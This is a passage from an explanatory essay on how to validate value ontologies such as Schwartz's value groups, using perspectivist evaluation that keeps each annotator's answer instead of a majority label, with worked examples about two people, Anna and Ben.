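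This difference could still have little to do with opposition. People who name values from neighbouring groups also have different priorities, and perhaps any difference is enough to make them feel a conflict. There are three ways to divide Schwartz's four groups into two opposed pairs, and he uses one of them. The researchers could calculate *r* and *f* for all three. If opposing conservation to self-enhancement, and openness to change to self-transcendence, predicted felt conflicts as well as Schwartz's pairing did, the study would not support the oppositions in the ontology.

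The module for Moral Foundations Theory opposes values only to violations, so its recall in such a study would be zero if both people in every pair named a value.

Testing for conflict within one person, such as Dora, who ranks both security and self-direction highest, needs a different study design. Participants could choose between options that serve opposed values in some cases and compatible values in others, and rate how torn they felt after each choice.

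### When there is no single correct answer

The study counts a conflict only if both people report one. But Anna may think she and Ben care about different things, while Ben thinks they only disagree about crime figures. The table would put them under "no felt conflict", and Anna's answer would disappear. The same happens to minority answers when researchers treat the majority label of several annotators as correct.

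De Giorgis and Gangemi say that a resource like theirs is difficult to validate because its subject matter is inherently subjective and there is no baseline for comparison. This is a good reason to distrust any single set of correct answers, but researchers can still test a program against what particular people say. In perspectivism, the approach that Dobrinoiu and colleagues follow, researchers keep each person's answer and judge a program by how well it predicts those answers.

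Suppose three of five readers find security in Anna's message and two find power. If researchers treat the majority's answer as correct, a program that is 100% sure of security gets a perfect score. If they instead compare its probability with the share of readers who chose security, its squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while a program that assigns security a probability of 60% has no error. The second program also warns Anna that two in five readers may misunderstand her.

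Some disagreement between readers comes from carelessness, and a program should not have to predict it. To detect it, researchers can ask the same readers again a few weeks later. A reader who finds power in the message both times is probably reporting her interpretation. If she finds tradition the second time instead, at least one of her answers was probably a slip or a guess.

The right way to check an answer also depends on the question. A reasoner can compute what follows from the axioms. Readers can report what a message conveys to them, and their answers may legitimately differ. Ben is usually the best authority on what Ben values, although his choices may give others reason to doubt what he says he values.

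Anna and Ben may disagree about whether they have a value conflict. The Value Awareness Engineering ontology could store both of their answers. A program that predicted both answers correctly could tell them that they disagree about whether their dispute is about values.
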